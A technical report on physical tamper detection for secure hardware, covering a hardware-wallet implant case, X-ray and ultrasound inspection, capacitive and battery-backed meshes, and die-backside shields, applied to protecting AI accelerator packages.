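A series of thefts in autumn 2026 shows where X-rays are useful. Hardware wallets are pocket-sized devices that hold the keys to their owner's cryptocurrency. Ledger, a French maker, found that someone had added a circuit board to wallets sold by CryptoBilis, a reseller in South-East Asia. According to Ledger's security team, cited in The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units* (2026), the implant captures the 24-word recovery phrase during set-up and sends it out over a mobile network. Anyone with that phrase can rebuild the wallet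 elsewhere and empty it. The implant didn't alter the wallet's secure chip or operating system.

The ordinary checks did not detect the tampering. Mark Karpelès, former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, bought a tampered wallet in Malaysia. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), he said that it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's Genuine Check. That check relies on a private key that each wallet generates during manufacture and never releases, so it tests only the chip, not the parts around it. Ledger's *Threat Model* calls anti-tamper seals trivial to clone and warns that people can open and close a package without damaging one.

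Comparing an X-ray picture with the design is a good way to detect this attack. The implant's maker had to find room for a board with a microcontroller, an antenna and a mobile chip. Slides by the hardware hacker Joe Grand, of Grand Idea Studio, show that to fit the implant into one Ledger Nano X, the attacker used a smaller battery and replaced the battery's temperature sensor with a fixed resistor. An X-ray picture at 25 micrometres per pixel should easily show the extra board and the smaller battery.

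Ledger began offering temporary inspections, including X-ray examination, at its factory in Vierzon, France, according to Coin Insider's *Ledger Warns Berlin Wallet Buyers as Hardware Tampering Probe Expands*. By then it had identified tampered devices in Berlin and received reports of two more in Dubai. In a statement of 18 November, quoted in The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026), Ledger said the number of devices was small but it expected to find more. It did not say how many devices had been tampered with, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the X-rays find an implant.

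Trezor, a Czech rival whose wallets CryptoBilis also sold, had more trouble establishing the facts. On 13 October its chief commercial officer wrote that there was "not a single piece of evidence" that anyone had compromised its devices. Zetter (2026), in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, reported the same day that Grand had found implants in two Trezors and told the company in August. At the end of October, Trezor said it had examined four customers' devices and found no tampering, according to The Block's *Trezor reports suspected hardware implant in Safe 5 sold by CryptoBilis* (2026). Four clean devices are weak evidence about a reseller's whole stock when nobody knows what share of it is bad. Two weeks later, Trezor confirmed implants in three Safe 5 wallets. Its laboratory had examined only one of them and had confirmed the other two from owners' photographs of the inside,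 according to unwire.hk's *正品 Trezor 硬件錢包被做手腳 3 部 Safe 5 經授權商售出可偷恢復詞* (2026).

Trezor told owners not to weigh or open their wallets, according to Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026). The customer who reported the first confirmed implant had noticed a difference in weight, but small differences can have innocent causes. X-raying a closed wallet avoids both this ambiguity and the damage from opening it, but the owner must send the device away and trust whoever runs the machine and holds the reference picture. Wallet buyers already depend on Ledger, so this requires little extra trust from them. Two governments checking each other's data centres would have to agree on who supplies the reference and who operates the scanner.

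Tampering is harder to detect by X-ray in an AI package than in the wallet. The wallet's plastic case had room for a whole circuit board, and the thief needed only to read a small screen. Someone tapping a memory connection would add much less metal, perhaps a few fine wires, in a region already crowded with solder and copper. A gold wire might still show, but a copper track one micrometre thick absorbs only about 0.04 per cent of the beam at 100 kiloelectronvolts.

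### What stays invisible

The scans in the table can't detect altered logic inside a die, because the transistors are tens of times smaller than the finest scan's pixels, and changing how they connect need not change the die's outline or weight. Specialised X-ray microscopes at particle accelerators can resolve a chip's wiring, but typically only in a tiny sample cut from the chip. X-rays also can't reveal a stored key or whether the firmware is genuine.

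A lookalike die with the same size, thickness and bump pattern would pass a comparison with the design. It might fail a comparison with the enrolled scan, because the attacker has to remake the solder joints and the new ones would have different voids, but only if the scan is fine enough to show them. Neither comparison would catch a lookalike that the factory fitted before enrolment. An electronic fingerprint of the die, taken when the wafer was made, could catch it because the fingerprint depends on the circuits instead of the solder.

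An attacker who lifts the lid, probes the chip and glues the lid back may leave the solder intact and disturb mainly the lid adhesive. Many adhesives barely absorb X-rays, so a scan could miss the tampering. A manufacturer could, in principle, mix tungsten particles into the adhesive. A particle 50 micrometres across absorbs about a third of the beam at 100 kiloelectronvolts, so even a coarse scan could record the particle pattern through the lid. The manufacturer would need to show that the particles don't weaken the bond or short-circuit nearby parts.

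Ultrasound can show some of what X-rays miss at a glued joint. An acoustic microscope sends pulses through water into the package and times the echoes, which follow the same reflection formula as the voltage steps in reflectometry. An air gap reflects almost the whole pulse, even if it barely shows in an X-ray image, so a poorly reglued lid or a lifted die edge stands out. The need for water is a drawback, and resolution is limited. At 50 megahertz the wavelength in silicon is about 170 micrometres, and higher frequencies give finer detail but don't reach as deep. Any air space under the lid also hides everything behind it. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared, pass through plastic and resin but not metal. Harrison and colleagues mention them as a way to analyse materials. They could reveal a patch in a coating or in moulding compound, but not anything under a copper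 lid.

These scans each record a single moment, so an attacker could attach a probe after one inspection and remove it before the next. Inspectors would detect this only if the work left a lasting mark.

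## Active meshes and capacitive envelopes

Unlike an X-ray scan, a mesh can detect an opening while it happens, because a monitoring circuit inside the protected module measures the mesh continuously. In the simplest design, the mesh is one long conducting track that zigzags over the whole surface in a loop, and the circuit sends a small current through it. If a drill cuts the track, the current stops. If the drill instead smears two stretches of track together, the current takes a shorter path and the loop's resistance falls. The circuit erases the module's keys in either case.

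### IBM's modules and their batteries

*Tamper Resistance* describes how IBM refined this design over several generations of bank security modules. In the mid-1980s, its µABYSS system had loops of thin nichrome wire set in epoxy around the electronics. An attacker could slowly erode the epoxy to expose the wires without breaking them, then bridge them. The next module, the 4753, had a metal shield and a membrane printed with conductive ink. In the 4758, four overlapping zigzag patterns ran through a sheet of urethane. IBM potted the sheet in a chemically similar material, so that someone cutting into the module had trouble finding the tracks.

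The best-known product of this kind was an envelope from W. L. Gore. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes the version on an IBM module. Its tracks wind through four layers with no visible gaps, and the spacing on the finest layer is at most 300 micrometres. The layout differs from one device to the next, and the tracks are hard to see in X-ray images. The envelope was off the market by 2019. It had come from a single supplier using specialised equipment, which is a risk for anyone who builds a product around such an envelope.

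The monitor and the key memory need power from the day the factory arms them, including during delivery. Makers typically send such modules by priority freight, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because a cold or rough journey can set off the alarm. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765, a successor to the 4758. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost and nobody can tell whether the enclosure stayed intact afterwards. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, acknowledge that battery-backed designs detect and respond at once, but argue that a circuit that uses little enough power to run on a battery for years can't measure sensitively.

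HP's Atalla module shows how coarse a certified mesh can be. Two covers clamp together over the circuit board, and prying them apart relieves the pressure on the board and opens several electrical contacts. The covers carry a single loop with tracks 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart, and ten batteries keep the monitor running. HP obtained level 3 and level 4 certificates for the module under the US standard. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erases its keys outside a certain temperature range. A buyer who cares about small holes therefore needs the mesh dimensions as well as the certificate.

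### The smallest hole that always cuts a track

Suppose that tracks of width *w* repeat at a pitch *p*, the distance from the left edge of one track to the left edge of the next. In the worst case, the hole begins just inside the left edge of a track and leaves a sliver of it intact. The hole then has to reach the right edge of the next track before it cuts anything through. The smallest diameter that guarantees a complete cut is therefore

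*D* = *p* + *w*

With 100-micrometre tracks and 100-micrometre gaps, *p* is 200 micrometres and *D* is 300 micrometres. For HP's mesh, *D* is 3 millimetres. A 1-millimetre drill could pass between two of its tracks without touching either.

A second layer helps if its tracks lie under the gaps of the first. Seen from above, there is then a track every *w*, so *D* falls to 2*w*. Immler and colleagues use this to interpret a test rule for payment terminals, which specifies tracks 6 mil (about 150 micrometres) wide and the same distance apart, as corresponding to a hole of about 300 micrometres. They knew of no commercial mesh with finer tracks than a hole of that size requires.

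Smaller holes may still sever a track. For a randomly placed hole with diameter *D* between *w* and *p* + *w*, the chance of severing a track in one layer is (*D* − *w*)/*p*. For a 200-micrometre hole in the 100-micrometre mesh, that chance is one in two. A second layer at right angles to the first raises the chance of severing at least one track to three in four. Immler and colleagues say that a hole of this size is certain to sever one, which seems too optimistic for crossed layers.

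They chose 300 micrometres partly because of the tools an attacker would need. Needles for probing chips have fine tips, but their shafts are about 500 micrometres thick. Thin drill bits are also short. As a rule of thumb, a bit can reach about 15 times its diameter, so a 0.3-millimetre bit goes 4.5 millimetres deep. In their design, the cover's surface is 7.4 millimetres above the circuit board, so reaching the board takes a bit at least 0.5 millimetres in diameter.

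An AI package has less height to spare. If a mesh lay 3 millimetres above the wires it protected, a drill bit 0.2 millimetres wide could reach them. To guarantee that a bit of that size cut a track, the tracks and gaps would have to be about 67 micrometres wide. Some manufacturers of flexible circuits can make tracks as narrow as 25 micrometres. But over a large area, etching faults break some tracks and join others, so more covers are rejected as the mesh gets finer.

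### A mesh that produces its own key

A battery-free design measures the mesh each time it starts and derives the decryption key from the result. Tuyls and colleagues used the same approach in a coating for a single chip. *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) proposed an envelope that works this way and also checks its tracks for breaks, but it needed a custom manufacturing process. A prototype circuit for such enclosures read 128 values, each in under 0.6 milliseconds, with noise of about 0.3 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a nanofarad).

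The 2019 design replaces the envelope with two covers, one above the circuit board and one below. The covers are ordinary flexible printed circuits that many factories can produce. A vertical structure inside the board blocks access from the edges. In slides for a conference in Atlanta, Immler and colleagues rate envelopes as harder to make than covers but geometrically more secure.

Each cover is 243 micrometres thick and has five conducting layers. Two of them form the mesh, one with 16 transmitting electrodes and the other with 16 receiving electrodes, separated by 12 micrometres of plastic film. Grounded copper shields lie on both sides of the mesh, and the last layer carries the connections. Each electrode is a single track that winds over the cover and returns to the connector. Its length isn't stated, but the track spacing and the number of crossings imply about 6 metres.

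Every transmitting electrode crosses every receiving electrode about 1,800 times. Each crossing is a capacitor of roughly 27 femtofarads, and together the 1,800 crossings form a larger capacitor of about 50 picofarads. With 16 electrodes of each kind, the mesh has 256 of these larger capacitors. Etching leaves the copper slightly uneven, so no two capacitors are exactly alike.

Capacitance is much better than resistance at revealing partial damage. A 200-micrometre hole that removes half the width of a 6-metre track along 0.2 millimetres would raise the track's resistance by about 0.003 per cent, as much as warming the copper by a hundredth of a degree. The same hole would reduce the capacitance between the two layers by about 20 femtofarads on average.

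Measuring 20 femtofarads on top of 50,000 takes a trick. The circuit drives two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with sine waves of 33.3 kilohertz that are exactly opposite in phase. If both had the same capacitance to the receiving electrode, their currents would cancel. What remains is a current of size

*I* = 2π*f* *V* Δ*C*

where *f* is the frequency, *V* the amplitude of the wave and Δ*C* the difference between the two capacitances. With 1 volt and a difference of 30 femtofarads, the current is about 6 nanoamperes, whereas either electrode alone would produce about 10 microamperes. The cancellation happens inside the cover, so errors in the amplifiers can't swamp the small difference. Pairing the electrodes reduces the 256 capacitors to 128 differences.

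Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers on the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room. The capacitance differences had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads. The noise was 1.7 femtofarads for a single reading and 0.5 for an average of ten, and measuring the whole cover with ten readings took 384 milliseconds. With this averaging, the standard deviation was nearly 60 times the noise, compared with 19 times in the coating of Tuyls and colleagues.

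Temperature changed the values more than noise did. The researchers tested three covers from −20 to 60 °C, with the circuit also in the chamber. Subtracting the average of each group of 16 values removed most of the drift, leaving under about 1.7 femtofarads in the group they show. To allow for this, they had to widen the step between key symbols to about 6.6 femtofarads. An intact cover could still have a few wrong values, typically fewer than three to five of the 128, which error correction has to fix.

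They also aged some covers with repeated cycles of drying at 110 °C and exposure to 90 °C at 85 per cent humidity. Most capacitances returned to within 0.4 femtofarads of their enrolled values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which had no resin to hold them in place during the test. The test did not include the measuring circuit. The upper limit for the circuit and covers together was 60 °C, so a mesh close to a hot AI die would need new tests. Getting heat out through a polymer foil would be a separate problem.

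### From power-on to a running machine

When the power comes on, the measuring unit starts sending two independent "heartbeat" signals to the computer it protects. One is a pulse whose frequency varies at random, and the other is a steady alarm line. The computer locks on to both before doing anything else, so that an attacker can't silence the alarm later by quickly tampering with a single wire.

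The unit then looks for cut or joined tracks. It applies a voltage to one end of each transmitting electrode and checks the far ends of all of them. A missing voltage means a cut, and a voltage on a neighbour means a short circuit. It tests the receiving electrodes with a small current instead, because a voltage would overload their sensitive amplifiers.

If the tracks are whole, the unit measures the capacitances, corrects errors in the result to produce a key, and uses the key to decrypt the computer's firmware and secrets. The key stays inside the unit, which takes encrypted data from the computer and returns it decrypted, so an attacker who exploits a software flaw in the computer can't simply copy the key.

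Once the computer has started, its memory holds the secrets unencrypted and drilling a hole can no longer affect the key, so the unit keeps measuring. It repeats the check for cuts and shorts, and raises the alarm if any capacitance difference is too far from its start-up value or changes too fast between two readings. It also measures the total capacitance at each crossing point of two electrodes, and treats a deviation of more than 15 per cent from the average over the cover as tampering. Any failed check erases the secrets and stops the heartbeat.

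Without averaging, one capacitance sweep of all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds. A spike driven in at 1 metre per second would cross the 7.4 millimetres between the cover and the board in about 7 milliseconds. The check for cuts is quicker because it only compares voltages, so it is the better defence against a sudden blow, while the capacitance sweep is suited to detecting slow, careful attacks.

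A dedicated chip shortens the sweep. Ferres, Immler and colleagues (2018) built one, described in *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures*, that reads a 16 × 16 mesh in 19.7 milliseconds with a noise limit of 0.46 femtofarads. The circuit in the 2019 cover needs 384 milliseconds to reach roughly the same noise. Immler and colleagues estimate that reading all 16 receiving electrodes at once would bring a sweep below 5 milliseconds.

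### Drilling tests

Immler and colleagues drilled through several covers and counted how many of the 128 differences moved far enough to give a wrong symbol in the key:

| Hole | Repair | Wrong values out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | None | 127 |
| 0.3 mm, different position on another cover | None | 47 |
| 5 mm | Cut tracks rejoined with thin copper wire | 18 |
| 0.3 mm | Cut tracks rejoined | 8 |

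They had to switch off the check for cut tracks to get the results for unrepaired holes, because the check would have stopped the start-up before the unit derived a key. A hole affects many values because it cuts at least one electrode in each layer, and each electrode contributes to a whole row or column of the grid. They expect one unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole to affect at least 23 values.

In the 5-millimetre test, the researchers made the attack easier by opening the target chip beforehand, leaving out the heat sink and repairing the inner layer before mounting the cover. In a finished module, an attacker would have to repair the inner layer through the outer one. Even under these easier conditions, 18 values stayed wrong.

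The repaired 0.3-millimetre hole leaves eight wrong values, not far above the three to five that temperature alone can produce, so the error correction has to tolerate the temperature errors but reject the hole. If an attacker could also read the 120 good values through the hole, a computer search for the missing part of the key would be feasible. Immler and colleagues concede this, but they know of no way to read the values through a hole so small.

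Measuring total capacitance revealed the repaired holes, large and small. However, the measurement is used only as a yes-or-no test, and its result is not part of the key. An attacker who could disable that test inside the chip would have only the eight wrong values left to deal with. Immler and colleagues suggest including the total capacitances in the key derivation, which would make a repair harder to hide.

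The group tested only the mesh on the top cover, not the seam between cover and board, and omitted the resin that a finished product would have. The resin should make attacks harder. The seam could be easier or harder to attack than the mesh, and it deserves separate tests because attackers can choose where to work. In the Atlanta slides, Immler and colleagues call the result "only a tiny step" towards enclosures without batteries, and say that off-the-shelf manufacturing limits how well a cover can resist repair.

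### What happens while the power is off

A battery-free mesh does nothing until the device is switched on, unlike a battery-backed mesh, which erases the keys if someone drills into it in storage. An attacker can therefore work slowly, opening the mesh, failing, attempting a repair and trying again without setting off an alarm. For this reason, Immler and colleagues take the extra time to average ten readings at start-up, when the measurement has to reveal even the most patient tampering.

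An attacker can steal less from a machine that is off. Its stored data are encrypted with a key that doesn't exist until the next start. In an AI accelerator, the model's weights sit in HBM, a kind of DRAM, which loses its contents soon after the power goes. However, *Tamper Resistance* reports that modern DRAM keeps data for several seconds, and longer when cold. A protected accelerator should therefore overwrite its memory as it shuts down, and it needs enough stored energy to finish if someone cuts the power.

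A more serious danger is an alteration that an attacker makes with the power off and uses later, such as a probe left on a memory wire. The start-up measurement would have to detect the damage to the mesh. If it did, the key would be wrong, and an accelerator that needs the key to start would never load a model for the probe to read.

A battery-free mesh is not enough for an owner who wants to know about a tampering attempt immediately, or for a treaty that requires an opened device to disable itself on the spot. Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery inside or outside the enclosure to keep the sensors running when external power fails. Batteries bring back the shipping and storage problems, and a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have at least 100,000 to maintain. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues lean towards PUF enclosures, with active probing once the power is on, but in 2025 they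 still presented them as something to explore.

Shipping creates a different problem for battery-free modules, because the manufacturer enrols the module at the factory and its values may have drifted by the time it arrives. *FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021) combines the envelope, sensor chip and key management into one design for a bank-style security module, with procedures for shipping and re-enrolling it. Re-enrolment is safe only if the old key is first used to prove that the module is intact, or if a trusted person inspects it.

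### Ways around a mesh, and the design answers

Bridging a track is the oldest attack. On a simple loop, an attacker can measure the resistance and put a matching resistor across the section to be cut, so the monitor detects no change. Designers make the tracks harder to find and reach by overlapping several layers, using a resin that resembles the carrier, and changing the layout from device to device. Capacitive sensing makes bridging harder because the wire adds its own capacitance and disturbs the fields around it. Repair is still possible, as the eight wrong values show. Immler and colleagues would like a carrier containing random insulating particles, or track materials that are difficult to reconnect.

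An attacker might also cut out a piece of mesh and replace it with a matching piece from another cover. Immler and colleagues lacked the tools to try this. They expect differences between production batches to show up in the measurements, but this is untested.

Measuring the mesh with external equipment to compute the key looks difficult. A good microprobe adds more than 20 femtofarads, about three times the step between key symbols, and the attacker would have to connect all the electrodes properly while removing parts of the shield. Immler and colleagues could see the tracks through the copper shield in two- and three-dimensional X-ray images, but couldn't work out the capacitances from them. The images clearly showed a 0.2-millimetre drill hole, so an inspector could use X-rays to check a mesh that is switched off.

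The monitor can be easier to attack than the mesh. In many battery-backed designs, the whole enclosure reports through one alarm line on the circuit board, which an attacker can cut or feed a false "all clear" signal. Deriving a key removes this single signal, and putting the measurement logic deep inside a chip makes it harder to reach. The two heartbeats serve the same purpose. Petrie and Aarne go further by proposing a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. They also want the layout to prevent an attacker from reaching any register or wire that carries the key without first destroying the PUF.

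The tamper response can also fail if the memory is cold or an attacker cuts the supply before the erasure finishes. Designers usually counter this with temperature alarms, circuits that overwrite the memory instead of just cutting its power, and enough stored energy inside the boundary to finish overwriting.

The well-known break of IBM's 4758 coprocessor exploited its software and used none of these routes. Ross Anderson and his students at Cambridge spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758, but *Tamper Resistance* reports, "We never figured out how to attack the hardware of the 4758." Anderson and Mike Bond instead broke CCA, the banking application that most customers ran on it. CCA's command interface had flaws inherited from older devices with which it had to stay compatible. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module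 leak PINs or keys while the envelope stayed intact.

Other makers' modules have had similar problems. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them load their own firmware and extract all its secrets. An AI accelerator continually accepts programs and data from its host through a much larger interface than a bank module's, and a mesh can't distinguish harmful commands from ordinary ones.

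## Shields built into or fitted around multi-die modules

The covers and envelopes on bank modules enclose a whole circuit board. A shield inside the package sits much closer to the silicon and leaves an attacker less room to work, but it has to share the space with cooling, power and thousands of signal connections. What it covers depends on where it goes:

| Position | What it covers | Connection to the monitoring circuit | What stays open |
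|---|---|---|---|
| Second die bonded to the die backside | The whole back of one die | Vertical connections through the silicon | Sides, underside and neighbouring dies |
| Metal track on or in the die backside | The back of one die, except for the gaps between tracks | Through the silicon, or over the edge by bond wires | The same, plus the gaps |
| Under the lid | Every die below the lid, from above | Solder joints or contacts around the edge | Underside, and the sides unless the joints are close together |
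| In the moulding compound | The tops and sides of whatever the compound surrounds | Probes beside or inside the compound | Underside, and any die face left bare for cooling |
| In the substrate or interposer wiring | The underside | The same solder joints that carry other signals | Top, sides, and the openings for power and data |

### Metal tracks on the die backside

The simplest built-in shield is a metal track that winds back and forth across the back of the die. CEA-Leti, a French microelectronics research institute, described one in *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017) and *Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs* (Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues, 2017). According to eeNews Europe's *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks*, the track lies between two layers of polymer. The outer layer hides the track by blocking infrared light, and the inner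 one is meant to detect chemical attacks. Damage to the track changes its resistance, and the chip can respond by deleting its secrets. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes a similar shield with weak points that make the die break if an attacker tries to thin it.

CEA-Leti reported that its demonstration was effective and expected the cost to be low, since the shield needs only a few extra steps of standard packaging. On a large die, however, resistance is a coarse measure of tampering. A track 10 micrometres wide that repeats every 20 micrometres would have 1,300 straight runs and a length of about 43 metres on a die of 26 by 33 millimetres, the reticle limit. An attacker who joins two neighbouring runs at their open end bypasses 66 millimetres of track and can then cut a slot 50 micrometres wide. This lowers the resistance by about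 0.15 per cent, as much as cooling the copper by 0.4 degrees would. A processor's temperature varies far more than that with its workload. The designer could compare the resistances of several interleaved tracks that warm up together, or put a second conductor in the gaps so that a bridge is likely to touch it.

*Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield made of a copper track in trenches about 10 micrometres deep in the back of a cryptographic chip. A current of less than 150 nanoamperes flows through the track. If someone cuts it, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises, and a one-bit memory cell records the alarm. A dummy track at the supply voltage lies beside the real one, so a bridge that touches both also sets off the alarm. The protection adds only 0.0025 per cent to the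 chip's size.

The detector works only when the chip has power. Miki and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacks they worry about need a running chip, and the detector will find a broken track when the chip next starts. It would miss a track that an attacker had cut and rejoined while the power was off.

The tracks are 15 micrometres wide with gaps of 10 micrometres, so copper covers about 60 per cent of the back. Miki and colleagues propose placing the registers that matter for the key under the copper, where a laser can't reach them. This suits a small cryptographic circuit, but in an AI processor, model weights pass through logic all over the die, and much of that logic would lie under gaps.

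### Connecting the back to the front

The transistors that monitor the track are on the other face of the die. Miki and colleagues thinned the silicon to 40 micrometres so that they could connect the two with through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes. Cryptography Research's patent *Packaging techniques for backside mesh connectivity* argues that such vias are expensive and that a thin die is easier to attack with a focused ion beam.

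To illustrate the second objection, suppose the beam can make a hole ten times as deep as it is wide. A hole through 40 micrometres of silicon then needs to be only 4 micrometres wide, which fits between the tracks of Miki and colleagues. A hole through a 300-micrometre die would have to be 30 micrometres wide and would hit at least one track.

The patent's alternative is to run fine bond wires from the back of the die over its edge to the substrate. Traces in the substrate carry the signal under the die, and ordinary solder bumps bring it up to the front. A circuit on the front compares the tracks' impedance with stored values and stops cryptographic operations if they differ. In another version, the circuit derives a key from the tracks.

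Someone who lifts the lid could connect a matching resistor across the bond wires and then strip off the mesh, though key derivation would make this harder. The wires also loop above the die, but a processor like Rubin needs flat contact with its lid over as much of the surface as possible.

Through-silicon vias avoid the loops but can take up die area. *iPROBE*, an academic design that connects a shield on the back to one on the front, has an area overhead of 16 per cent, which would be about 137 square millimetres on a die at the reticle limit. The design by Miki and colleagues takes up far less space because its single track needs a via only at each end.

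### AMD's Versal TR

AMD uses a whole die as the shield. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's announcement of 12 November 2026, describes three tamper-resistant versions of Versal chips. These chips combine processor cores, programmable logic and circuits for AI calculations. AMD bonds a protection die full of sensors to the main compute die, covering its entire backside. The company calls this "active-on-active" because both dies contain working circuits. AMD says the protection die detects physical attacks, and the device will not boot if someone has tampered with the protection die or removed it.

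Bonding dies back to back is not new. Miki and colleagues mention earlier work that protected the back of one die with a second die's metal shield, but they objected to the extra size. CEA-Leti's track also predates AMD's product by nine years. AMD claims only the first FPGA-based device or adaptive system-on-chip with built-in protection against backside attacks, and TechRadar notes that this rests on AMD's own analysis of competing products. TechRadar also cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who in 2024 described backside defences that detect tampering as very effective but expensive and highly customised. An off-the-shelf part would remove much of that difficulty.

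AMD's product page, as TechRadar describes it, lists a sensor array across the full die and "cryptographic binding" between the two dies. AMD hasn't explained the binding, but TechRadar infers that it pairs each shield with its own compute die so an attacker can't fit a substitute.

The strength of such binding depends on how it works. The compute die might send the protection die a random number at each startup and check the reply against a secret that both hold. This would expose a substitute, but the check would end in a yes-or-no signal that an attacker might fake. Deriving the firmware key partly from the protection die would avoid this weakness. Either way, binding shows only that the right protection die is connected, so the sensors still have to detect any drilling through it.

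A patent application by Xilinx, the FPGA maker that AMD owns, gives one possible design for the sensors, although the product may differ. *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson et al., 2026) describes an array of small memory banks across nearly the whole top surface of the upper die. Each bank can contain chains of flip-flops, one-bit memory cells that pass their contents to the next cell at every clock tick. The lower die sends a test signal through the array and receives the result through vias. If someone has destroyed a cell or cut its wiring, the wrong bits come back. Circuits at the edge can read the array in opposite directions, which should help locate the damage.

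A chain like this is harder to bypass than a plain metal track, because bridging a damaged section shortens the chain and makes the bits arrive too early. Reading a chain of 10,000 cells at 100 megahertz takes a tenth of a millisecond, compared with 38 milliseconds for a capacitance sweep of the cover that Immler and colleagues built. The array would be weakest wherever the space between cells is wide enough for a narrow hole.

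The Versal TR devices also detect voltage disturbances that hit two supply lines at once. They have a sensor for memory ageing, which AMD includes among its safeguards for keys, perhaps because old keys can burn into memory. AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028 (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). Customers can already develop on standard chips that fit the same place on the board, then switch to the TR versions.

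Everything known about the shield's strength therefore comes from AMD, and independent laboratories can't test it until samples arrive. According to TechRadar, AMD states in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". The protection covers only the attack methods specified in the product documentation, which also defines its limits. The public product page doesn't link to that documentation, so a buyer should get it before comparing Versal TR with anything else. The documentation should also specify what a running chip does when the sensors detect an attack. AMD has announced only detection and a refusal to boot, which protects stored secrets but not data already in use.

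As TechRadar points out, the announcement changes nothing for AMD's EPYC server processors, where physical attacks remain out of scope.

### Closing the sides and the underside

A shield on the back of a die does not stop an attacker from coming in from the side. *Embedded package security tamper mesh* (Buer and Kaufmann, 2014), a Broadcom patent, addresses the top, sides and underside separately. Its method for the sides suits chips connected to the substrate by bond wires. Extra wires loop above and beside those carrying sensitive signals, forming a cage, and a circuit checks the cage for cuts and short circuits. In one example the protective wires are about 37 micrometres apart.

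AI dies connect through microbumps instead, so the patent's other design is more relevant. A second, smaller circuit board containing a mesh sits above the die, and a ring of solder balls connects it to spacers around the die. The monitoring circuit is inside the die. The solder balls are packed as closely as possible and alternate in polarity, so a metal probe that touches two neighbours causes a short circuit. Together, the mesh and ring protect the top and sides of the die.

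Scaled up to a package of 70 by 105 millimetres, the ring would be up to 350 millimetres long and, with a joint every 0.4 millimetres, would need about 875 joints. If each joint were 0.25 millimetres wide, the gaps would be 0.15 millimetres, narrower than the 0.3-millimetre hole that Immler and colleagues designed their mesh to detect. The top would be harder to shield, because a second circuit board over a 2,300-watt processor would block its cooling.

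Moulding compound can cover the sides without a ring of joints. *Highly secure packaging for off-the-shelf & future ICs* describes ChaXa, a CEA-Leti project that adds a layer of magnetic ferrite particles. An active probe sends an electromagnetic signal through the layer to a passive probe. Any distortion of the layer changes the signal, so the shield also monitors itself. A thin polymer film can add protection against lasers. CEA-Leti says ChaXa can be added during packaging and also works with existing chips, and its researchers are looking into 3D printing the ferrite mixture to reduce the cost. An AI package could use such a layer around the dies but not over them, where it would obstruct cooling. The rapidly changing currents in a large processor might also disturb the signal.

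Buer and Kaufmann propose protecting the underside with a mesh in the substrate, which ordinary manufacturing methods can produce. They also place sensitive signals at least two rows in from the edge of the solder-ball grid, where a probe can't easily reach them from the side.

This is much harder under an AI processor. A substrate of 70 by 105 millimetres with one ball per square millimetre has about 7,350 balls, and the mesh needs an opening for every connection that passes through it. An attacker could drill along one of these connections without touching the mesh. That destroys the connection, but losing one may not matter. At about 2,900 amperes and 1 ampere per ball, 2,900 balls would supply the current and the same number would return it. Losing one supply ball would raise the load on the others by about 0.03 per cent. To block this path, a design would need at least two mesh layers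 with their openings in different places, and the power connections would have to shift sideways between them.

### What an AI module would need

AMD's announcement describes a protection die on one main compute die. Rubin has two compute dies, plus input and output dies and eight memory stacks. Protection dies over two compute dies at the reticle limit would cover about 1,700 square millimetres, which would leave more than 40 per cent of a 3,000-square-millimetre interposer uncovered. The unencrypted links in AMD's multi-die FPGAs were in a similar uncovered area.

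The connections between dies are attractive targets. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) describes the first laser probing attack on chiplets, using dies made on a 16-nanometre process and joined by a silicon interposer. Signals between the dies were easier to read than signals within a die, probably because larger transistors drive the longer wires. Sensors that monitor signal delay did not detect the laser.

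A protection die would help against laser probing, which reads the driving transistors through the back of the compute die. At the other end of a memory connection, the stack's upper dies are in the way of the light. The more exposed route is mechanical, because an attacker could cut down through the narrow gap between a compute die and a memory stack and reach the interposer wires without touching the back of either die.

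Putting a protection die on every memory stack wouldn't close that gap, and it would require the memory makers to add vias, a monitoring connection and perhaps a shared key to a product they sell to many customers. Each added die could also fail to bond. If each bond succeeded 99 per cent of the time, all ten protection dies on a module with two compute dies and eight stacks would bond successfully about 90 per cent of the time. Testing each die before final assembly would catch many faults when they cost less. Ten sensors would raise about ten times as many false alarms as one.

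CEA-Leti's *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* proposes building a secure multi-chip package from unsecured chips, with the package providing all the protection. The company that assembles an AI module might fill the spaces between its dies with moulding compound, grind the top flat and lay one set of tracks across everything. Grinding would even out the heights of the dies and memory stacks, if the tallest have silicon to spare. Connections through the compound would carry the tracks' signal down to the interposer and on to a monitoring circuit in a compute die. The memory makers would have to approve the process but wouldn't have to redesign their chips. Nobody has shown that such tracks would work on a module as large and hot as Rubin, and the underside would still be unprotected.

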